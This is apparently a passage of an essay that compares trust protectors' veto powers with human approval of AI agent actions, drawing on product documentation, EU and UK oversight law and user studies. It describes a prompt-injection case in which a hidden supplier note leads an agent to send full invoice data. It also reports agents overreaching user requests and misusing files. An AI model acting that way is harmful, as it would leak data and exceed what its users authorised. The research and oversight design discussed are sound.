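The trustees of the X Trusts declared the protector schedule irrevocable in 1994, but paragraph 8 lets the protectors restrict their own powers by deed. Protectors who found the wider role too demanding could therefore agree to refuse consent only to unlawful or irrational proposals. As fiduciaries, they could not do this merely to save themselves work.

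### Tax

Macfarlanes warns that tax authorities might regard some protector powers as powers to distribute trust property, and that how much this matters depends on where the protector lives. Caen and Hall advise trustees of Guernsey trusts with links to other countries to check the tax consequences there. Neither says that a protector's wider role moves a trust's tax residence, or cites a decision to that effect. A settlor who wants a protector in a high-tax country should still take advice there before signing the deed, because the protector may be able to block every payment of capital and every vote on the family company's shares.

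## What a person approving an AI agent's action is asked to decide

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending emails, buying things or running code. Many agents wait for a person's approval before taking some of these actions. That person, the approver, is in much the same position as a protector. The agent proposes an action, and the approver can allow or block it, often with little guidance on what would justify a refusal. The trust cases do not discuss AI, so applying them here is an argument by analogy, not a statement of the law.

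### How approval works in current products

ChatGPT can use a web browser on a remote computer to fill in forms and click buttons for a user. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT should ask the user for confirmation before an action that could be hard to reverse or could create a financial, legal or other real-world commitment, such as a booking or payment. Permission to visit a website is separate, so a user who has allowed ChatGPT to use a travel site should still have to confirm a booking.

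ChatGPT can also act through apps the user has connected, such as an email account. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that the user may then see a card describing the app and the proposed action. ChatGPT may refuse some sensitive requests without asking the user.

In Manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In an example from Anthropic, the request shows a short description, "Run the test suite", then the exact command and the question "Do you want to proceed?"

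By November 2026, however, Anthropic had replaced Manual with "auto mode" as the default for people using Claude Code in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. In auto mode, a second AI model, instead of the user, reviews actions. It blocks those that go beyond the user's request, affect computer systems it does not recognise, or seem to result from hostile text the agent has read. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

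The French company Mistral has an agent called Work, which asks before it creates, changes, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* says that users can also see the agent's reasoning, the tools it uses and the information it gives them.

All three products let the approver agree once, agree in advance to similar actions, or refuse.

| Product | Approve once | Standing approval | Refuse |
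|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, connected apps | ChatGPT takes this action. | Depending on the option, ChatGPT may take later low-risk actions, or all supported actions, through the same account without asking. | ChatGPT does not take the action. |
| Claude Code, Manual mode | The agent takes this action and then receives any comment the user attached. | For commands, the approval usually covers matching commands in later sessions on the same project. For file edits, it lasts until the session ends. | If the user adds a comment, the agent receives it as the reason and carries on. Without a comment, it normally stops. |
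| Mistral Work | The agent takes this action and asks again next time. | The agent can use the same function for the rest of the session without asking. | The agent skips the step or asks how to proceed. |

The companies tell approvers what to look at but say little about what would justify a refusal. OpenAI asks users to review the app, the account and the proposed action. Mistral asks them to verify the recipients, subject, content and destination. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* listed details to check before confirming, including the recipient, the date and the price. By November, OpenAI had replaced the list with more general advice, even though the browser had since become able to make some payments.

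Anthropic comes closest to asking the approver to judge an action on its merits. Its guide for its browser agent, the *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, warns that "no mode replaces your judgment" and advises users to stay close when money or important files are at stake.

None of these companies requires users to approve a proposal that passes the suggested checks. The Board treated a bare requirement of consent as a veto, limited only by the deed or the general law. By the same reasoning, an approver may refuse even a sensible proposal.

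Users of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, can send approval requests to a reviewing AI system instead of answering them personally. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the reviewer checks for data theft, attempts to find passwords, lasting damage to security, and destructive actions. It must refuse critical-risk actions, and it may allow high-risk ones only if the user has given enough authority and no rule forbids them. The document gives no comparable test for a person who answers the same requests.

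### The £1,900 fare

In this invented example, Priya asks an agent to book her a return flight to Toronto for a meeting, on a budget of £2,000. The agent finds a non-refundable fare of £1,900 and asks her to approve it.

The organiser will not confirm the meeting for another week. The agent has this information, estimates a 10 per cent chance of cancellation, and forecasts that the fare will rise to £2,300 by then. Waiting would therefore cost £2,070 on average, and the later fare would exceed the budget. The agent concludes that buying now is better.

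Priya thinks the chance of cancellation is nearer 25 per cent. If she is right, waiting would cost only £1,725 on average. The two choices cost the same on average when the chance is about 17 per cent, and sensible people could disagree about whether the real chance is higher or lower.

Suppose an AI agent asks for approval to buy a plane ticket for a trip that might be cancelled. An approver with the narrow role checks the agent's authority, its information and whether its choice was reasonable. The fare is within the budget, the name and dates are correct, and the agent has considered the possible cancellation. A competent travel assistant could buy the ticket now, so this approver must agree. An approver with the wider role can refuse because the trip might not happen. Someone deciding afresh would search for flights herself and approve only the one she would have chosen.

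If the agent did not know that the meeting was unconfirmed, however, even a narrow approver could refuse, because the agent was not properly informed. This is probably a common reason for refusing, since users often know things they have not told the agent. Priya could supply the missing fact, and which role she had would matter only if the agent then proposed the same fare again.

Some products would not ask Priya to approve this purchase. Anthropic prohibits Claude in Chrome from making purchases, whatever permissions the user has given. Google's browser agent may ask the user to take over and finalise a payment, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. If Priya has to press the final button herself, she is the buyer and the agent has only prepared the purchase, so it would be strange to say that she must buy a ticket just because it is reasonable.

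### What the law requires

The main European rules on human oversight cover important decisions about individuals and systems that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. They do not cover Priya's flight. A better example is an employer whose agent sorts job applications and whose recruiter must approve each rejection.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes recruitment as a high-risk use of AI. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

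These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, but amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

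Article 14 is closer to the wider role. It requires that an overseer be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the system's output in any particular situation, and it does not limit this to output no reasonable person would accept. The recruiter could therefore keep an applicant even if the agent had defensible grounds for rejection.

But the Article is mainly about what overseers must be able to do, and gives little guidance on when they should do it. It also sets the aim of oversight, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This is a little like the rule that a protector must use his power for its proper purpose. A recruiter who overrode the agent to favour people from her old university would not be serving that aim.

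Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action in advance, but it does for some systems that identify people at a distance, such as those that match faces from a camera. Two competent people must normally verify each match separately before anyone acts on it. This looks more like the narrow role, but the distinction hardly matters there because the only question is whether the system identified the right person.

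Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An employer cannot avoid this restriction by having a recruiter approve every rejection without reading it. According to guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human oversight must be meaningful, not a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

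Similarly, under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not fully define the phrase, but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, has advised in its AI guidance that human reviewers should weigh and interpret a system's recommendation and consider other factors.

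These standards also resemble the wider role. A recruiter with the narrow role would have to approve a rejection that she thought mistaken but reasonable, so she would seem to lack authority to change the decision. Her employer could argue that she is meaningfully involved because she can stop irrational rejections, but that fits poorly with guidance that reviewers should weigh the recommendation.

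If the recruiter's involvement is not meaningful, EU law generally allows the employer to make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the applicant's explicit consent. UK law is now more permissive, but the employer must still let applicants obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

### Trust-law reasons that carry over

Birt thought that a protector who only repeated a court's check would be almost redundant. This argument is stronger for AI agents, because software can make many of the same checks at once and at little cost. Under the Agent Payments Protocol, a technical standard for purchases by AI agents, a user can set conditions in advance and let the agent buy within them. Priya could limit the agent to flights to Toronto on certain dates for less than £2,000. If her only task is to check that a £1,900 flight is within that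 limit, the software can do it without her.

Software can increasingly make less mechanical checks too. The reviewing model in Claude Code's auto mode checks whether an action goes further than the user asked, which is partly a question of authority and partly one of reasonableness. It has no information about whether Priya still wants to go to Toronto, so her time is better spent considering the merits of the action.

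A person's check of the basics still has some value. Anthropic warns that its rules match the text of a command, so a rule that blocks one way of publishing code can miss the same operation written differently. It also says that auto mode does not guarantee safety. An approver who sees that the agent is about to send a file to a stranger may catch something the software missed, just as a protector may notice that a careful trustee has taken no tax advice.

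The Board also thought the short list of acts needing consent in the X Trusts deeds pointed towards the wider role. ChatGPT's browser has a similar list, since it asks about actions that are hard to undo or that commit the user to something. It makes sense to ask Priya whether a non-refundable fare is a good idea. Claude Code in Manual mode is more like a deed that requires consent for nearly everything, and nobody expects a programmer to form a considered view on the merits of running the same tests again and again.

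Standing approval partly solves this problem. It works much like the waiver in paragraph 8 of the X Trusts schedule. The Board thought that waiver would be odd if the protectors' job was to prevent unlawful acts.

Some AI products similarly let users give up many chances to judge an action, but don't let them remove every safety limit. Even if a user always allows actions on a site, Claude in Chrome asks again before downloading a file and is still not allowed to buy anything. But Claude Code has a mode that skips almost all checks, which Anthropic recommends only for isolated environments where the agent cannot cause damage.

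Birt's ruling that a trustee must explain its reasons to a fiduciary protector applies well here, because Priya also needs to know the agent's reasons. If the request shows only an airline and a price, she cannot tell that the agent predicts the fare will rise or that it estimates a 10 per cent chance of cancellation. She might approve the fare without noticing that she disagrees with the agent on a point that should decide her answer.

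An agent acting for one user seldom has a trustee's grounds for keeping its reasons private, although it might when it handles other people's confidential information. Mistral shows users the agent's reasoning partly so that they can correct it early. But a written explanation may not accurately describe how the AI system arrived at its proposal, so Priya should also be able to see the fare conditions themselves.

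The rule against dictating carries over only when the approver is deciding on someone else's behalf. Birt's rule protects the settlor's decision to give one job to the trustee and another to the protector. Priya has not promised the agent any such division, and she can take back the whole job whenever she likes, so she may tell it that she will accept only the Tuesday morning flight. Claude Code lets a user give this sort of instruction by refusing an action and attaching a comment, which the agent receives as the reason.

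Suppose instead that Priya's employer lets staff book their own travel through the agent but requires a finance officer to approve each fare. An officer who rejected every flight until Priya's agent chose his favourite airline would be taking over her decision. The employer could reasonably adopt Birt's rule to prevent this. It could also choose the narrow role and require him to approve any sensible booking within the budget.

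### Where the comparison fails

The finance officer is closer to a protector than Priya is. A protector holds his power for the beneficiaries, while the agent is usually acting for Priya herself. She gave it the task and the budget, and the money is hers. She owes the agent neither loyalty nor fairness, and may refuse the fare because she dislikes the airline or no longer feels like travelling.

For this reason, the narrow role is not really an alternative to the wider one when an approver is deciding about her own affairs. Under the narrow role, she would have to buy a ticket the agent had chosen reasonably, even if she did not want it. She is more like the landlord in the Board's example, who may refuse consent in his own interests, or a settlor who has kept a personal power of veto.

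The choice is real when the approver is an employee or acts for other people. The recruiter can affect an applicant's livelihood without bearing the consequences herself. She may not be a fiduciary, but her employer's instructions, her contract, and discrimination and data protection law limit what she may do. Because those limits come from several sources, a company cannot rely on a single general duty to fill the gaps, as the Board could for the protectors of the X Trusts.

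Unlike a trustee, an agent also has no court it can ask to overturn a refusal or approve its proposal. If Priya refuses the fare for a foolish reason, the agent can explain itself or propose something else, but it has no right to insist.

Deadlock is much less of a concern for the agent than for a trustee. A trustee has its own duty to the beneficiaries, but the agent has no separate duty to get Priya to Toronto against her wishes. The fare may be gone by the time she answers, but that is her risk to take.

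Having no court matters more when she approves something by mistake, because nobody will examine the decision before the money leaves her account. Mistral warns that its stop button may not work in time and that users should treat an action as done once it has reached the outside system. A company or an individual can sue afterwards, but a lawsuit over a £1,900 fare would rarely be worth the cost.

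Claude Code's auto mode reverses the usual order of review, because the software can block an action and the user can often overrule the block. To let the agent overwrite the shared history of a project's code, the user has to name the particular branch, and the permission normally covers one action. Similarly, the X Trusts clause requires written consent "in each case" for dealings in the family company's shares. For some blocks, permission is not enough and the user has to leave auto mode.

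The greatest practical difference is the number and speed of requests. The protector in *Piedmont* took months to give its first reply, whereas a programmer using Claude Code in Manual mode may receive dozens of requests in a day. Reviewing sixty at two minutes each would take her two hours. She could not give each one anything like a protector's attention, and if she tried, she might as well do much of the work herself.

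The Board thought any significant extra cost was speculative, but an approver obviously has to spend attention on every request. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommended auto mode for long tasks and for "reducing prompt fatigue". A duty to judge the merits of every request would clearly be unrealistic.

An agent can make fewer approval requests by asking about the whole plan at once. In its manual setting, Claude in Chrome can propose the websites it will use and the approach it will take. If the user approves, the agent works within that plan and asks again only before taking certain sensitive steps or departing from the plan. The plan is easy to change at the proposal stage, as it is in early talks between a trustee and a protector.

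Approving a plan can be a poor substitute for approving the act itself. When Priya agrees that the agent should look for flights to Toronto, she does not yet know that the best fare will be non-refundable or that the meeting will still be unconfirmed. Her approval shows that she wants to go, but not that she would risk £1,900 before the meeting is confirmed, so the agent should ask her again before it pays.

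## How well human approvers judge

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone doesn't show whether they are paying attention, because careful users would also approve most requests if nearly all of them were for safe, routine commands. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, someone who reads every request and never makes a mistake will approve 99.9 per cent of them. To find out whether approvers are judging proposals, researchers have to look at what else the approvers do, or plant bad proposals and count how many are approved.

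### What users do with approval requests

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent shows them, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. A plan describes the work ahead, so a user can easily tell whether she wants it. Users may also reject a plan to ask for a small change, so the gap between the figures does not measure attention alone. Still, the figures show that people will refuse an agent when they have an opinion about what it proposes.

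By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's terminal users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips almost all checks.

The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of an earlier Anthropic study, describes how users' oversight of AI agents changes with experience. New users let the agent approve everything in about 20 per cent of sessions, and Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* puts the figure at over 40 per cent for people who have used it about 750 times. But experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in.

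Anthropic interpreted these figures as a sign that trust grew gradually, though it acknowledged that some users may just have been changing a default they disliked. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may instead come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep the work moving. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they also set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it and reviewed the results afterwards. A developer who clicks through requests may therefore still be supervising the agent in other ways.

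*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents misusing files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but allows whatever code the script contains.

### Can people spot a bad proposal?

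Anthropic tested human approvers by hiring 1,053 professional testers for what it told them was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The AI reviewer in auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

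The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a programmer with a real project. Anthropic also published the result to justify making auto mode the default, and it tested the kind of command auto mode is designed to block. Its data from real use show a smaller difference in the same direction. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. However, people who choose manual approval may do different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

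The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed. A person who repeats a safety check that software has already made therefore seems to add very little, which supports applying Birt's redundancy argument to AI agents.

A smaller university study, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), looked at mistakes that an automatic check had missed. The researchers asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the check in two, and passed the check despite containing a mistake in the other two. The researchers had warned participants that code could pass without meeting every requirement.

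Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden mistakes for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code was right at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the automatic check, but it was often the wrong kind. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 23 cases, participants made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example. In five others, they produced output that exposed the mistake but did not realise what it meant.

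The protector in *Piedmont* did something similar when it failed to notice that the UK tax advice was missing. An approver can overlook an omission even after reading everything he was given.

Knowledge of the subject helped. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden mistakes, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This slightly supports choosing an approver who knows the work, or the family, over one who only has experience of approving things.

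### The number of requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention. In the study of 1,053 testers, people refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

This probably overstates how certain the effect of fatigue is. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who had answered 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start, and Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing at random.

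*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. Developers there propose code changes in pull requests, which colleagues review before the changes are merged into the company's shared code. These reviewers resemble protectors more than most users of AI agents do, because they judge someone else's proposal on the company's behalf.

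In June 2025 the company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study, about 90 per cent of pull requests were labelled as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had roughly tripled since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only by half, so each had about twice as many to review.

The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. It looks as though reviewers had a fixed amount of attention and handled the extra work by approving it. Meanwhile, automated review grew from about 19 to 84 per cent of pull requests.

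He et al. describe the share of pull requests that developers eventually merged as essentially flat, although it gradually fell from 91 to 85 per cent. The merge rate is almost no evidence of how well developers review, because a reviewer who approves everything unread will also have a high one.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change is more useful, and it fell slightly. It should have risen if careless approvals had let through a lot of code that quickly broke something. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

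These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. They do not show that the human reviewers did a good job, because the code may have been good already or the automated reviewers may have caught the faults. Counting reversals also misses faults that nobody has noticed or that someone fixed with new code instead of undoing the old, and a badly designed program may take years to become expensive.

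There is also some evidence that reviewers still engaged with the changes they did examine. AI-written changes received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to merge after the first human review than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

If too many requests cause the problem, the obvious remedy is to send fewer. Yan (2026) tested two ways to reduce requests in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, with 113 participants who did not work in software. The participants supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of emails, a trip to the airport and similar tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

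One group was asked to approve each action. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participant. A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing for each whether to allow it, forbid it or have the agent ask.

People in the second group saw ten requests, compared with 18 in the first group, and seven of the ten went beyond the task. They approved 46 per cent of those seven, compared with 40 per cent in the first group. So removing the routine requests did not make people noticeably stricter about the rest. But the session took about eleven minutes, and 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone.

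### Do explanations help?

Most approval requests in current products are a single line containing a raw command, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when approvers see more information.

In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file and ask for approval to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the request looks wrong. The approver can see the problem only by learning how the agent made the file.

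The researchers divided 80 volunteers equally among four versions of the approval screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
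| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show what the action would lead to | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Approvers who were given more evidence approved fewer unsafe requests, but they took twice as long and refused a few more legitimate ones. Most of the improvement came from giving them the facts. Arranging the same facts more helpfully may have reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points, but that is an estimate, and the plausible range is from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Even with the best screen, approvers let through almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, and people who rarely see an unsafe request might do worse.

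The explanations in this study came from a separate program that recorded what the agent had done, not from the agent. Approvers could open the records behind each statement. These explanations were more like a trustee's accounts and minutes than its arguments for a payment.

Hossain and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations made people rely on AI too much unless the explanations also made its answers easier to check. They also report that a screen tested in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) helped people find an agent's errors faster but increased their false confidence. Priya would therefore get more help from a link to past fares, which she can check, than from the agent's bare statement that the fare to Toronto will probably rise.

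Another approach is to make people engage with a problem before or while they receive AI help. Dissanayake and colleagues cite work from 2021 on this method, called "cognitive forcing". Priya, for example, might have to write down her own estimate of the chance of cancellation before seeing the agent's. If she wrote 25 per cent and then saw the agent's 10 per cent, she could hardly miss the disagreement.

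A protector who writes down £300,000 before reading the trustee's proposal for Maya may find it harder to accept £800,000. That is close to the mistake Binnington criticised in the Summit Services case. It might be safer to ask the approver to write down the facts that would worry him rather than the answer he would choose.

### Checking rules or judging merits?

Approvers in both the narrow and the wider role should refuse a dangerous command, a file that breaks the user's instructions, or code that does not do what it is supposed to do. Most of the experiments therefore test work that both roles involve, and people did it badly. This weakens the practical argument that the narrow role is the easy one, but it does not show that people are any better at judging merits.

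Yan's study provides a little more evidence of how people judge the merits of a request, because the participants were deciding what an agent could do for them. In the group asked to approve every action, 88 per cent let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21 per cent let it announce publicly that they were travelling. They evidently distinguished harmless favours from unwelcome ones.

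Yan counts both as overreach because the user had asked for neither. This is the right standard for a narrow approver acting on someone else's behalf, since the agent had no authority to do either. But a person deciding about her own affairs can extend the agent's authority by agreeing. If she thinks $12 travel insurance is a good idea, approving it is not a failure of oversight. Some approvals that Yan treats as mistakes may have been reasonable on the merits.

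Not all the decisions were so carefully considered. When the agent asked people in the third group about the same seven actions, they approved 67 per cent, compared with 40 per cent in the first group. This is partly because the strictest people in the third group had forbidden some actions in advance and never saw those requests. But even counting the actions their rules blocked, the third group stopped only about 40 per cent, while the first stopped 60 per cent. The settings screen should not affect people's opinions about travel insurance that much. Yan did not assign everyone in the third group at random, so the exact difference is uncertain.

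The third group could also have set rules to replace case-by-case judgment, but they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. People seem to want the right to decide each case even if they don't use it much.

### An experiment on the two roles

None of these studies compared approvers told to take the narrow role with approvers told to take the wider one. An experiment making that comparison should have people decide whether to approve proposals on someone else's behalf, because the narrow role makes little sense for a person's own affairs.

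Participants could work on a company's travel desk and approve bookings that an AI agent proposes for an employee. They and the agent would have the same file of company rules, trip details and the employee's past bookings. Before the experiment, experienced travel managers would decide which proposals were reasonable, and the employee would say which ones she wanted. This would give four kinds of proposal.

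| Proposal | Narrow role | Wider role |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks a company rule or overlooks an important fact | Refuse | Refuse |
| Reasonable, and the employee wants it | Approve | Approve |
| Reasonable, but the employee does not want it | Approve | Refuse |
| Reasonable and acceptable to the employee, though another booking would suit her slightly better | Approve | Approve |

An approver with the wider role who often refused the last kind would be deciding afresh, as Birt said a protector must not.

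The researchers would assign people at random to the narrow role, the wider role, or a version of the wider role in which software had already checked the rules. Half of each group would write down their concerns before seeing the agent's proposal. Each person would receive 60 requests, and only three would break a rule or overlook a fact, because bad proposals are rare in real work. Placing those three at random would show whether people become less careful as they go on.

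To detect an increase from 30 to 40 per cent in the share of these bad proposals that people catch, the experiment would need about 360 decisions on them in each group, by the usual statistical standards. At three decisions per person, that is 120 people in each group, and somewhat more in practice because one person's decisions are likely to resemble each other.

If people with the wider role caught as many bad proposals as the others and stopped more of the bookings the employee did not want, a company would have good reason to give its approvers that role. If judging the merits distracted them from the rules, the company could have software check the rules instead. If both groups were approving almost everything by the sixtieth request, the company would do better to reduce the number of requests before choosing a role.
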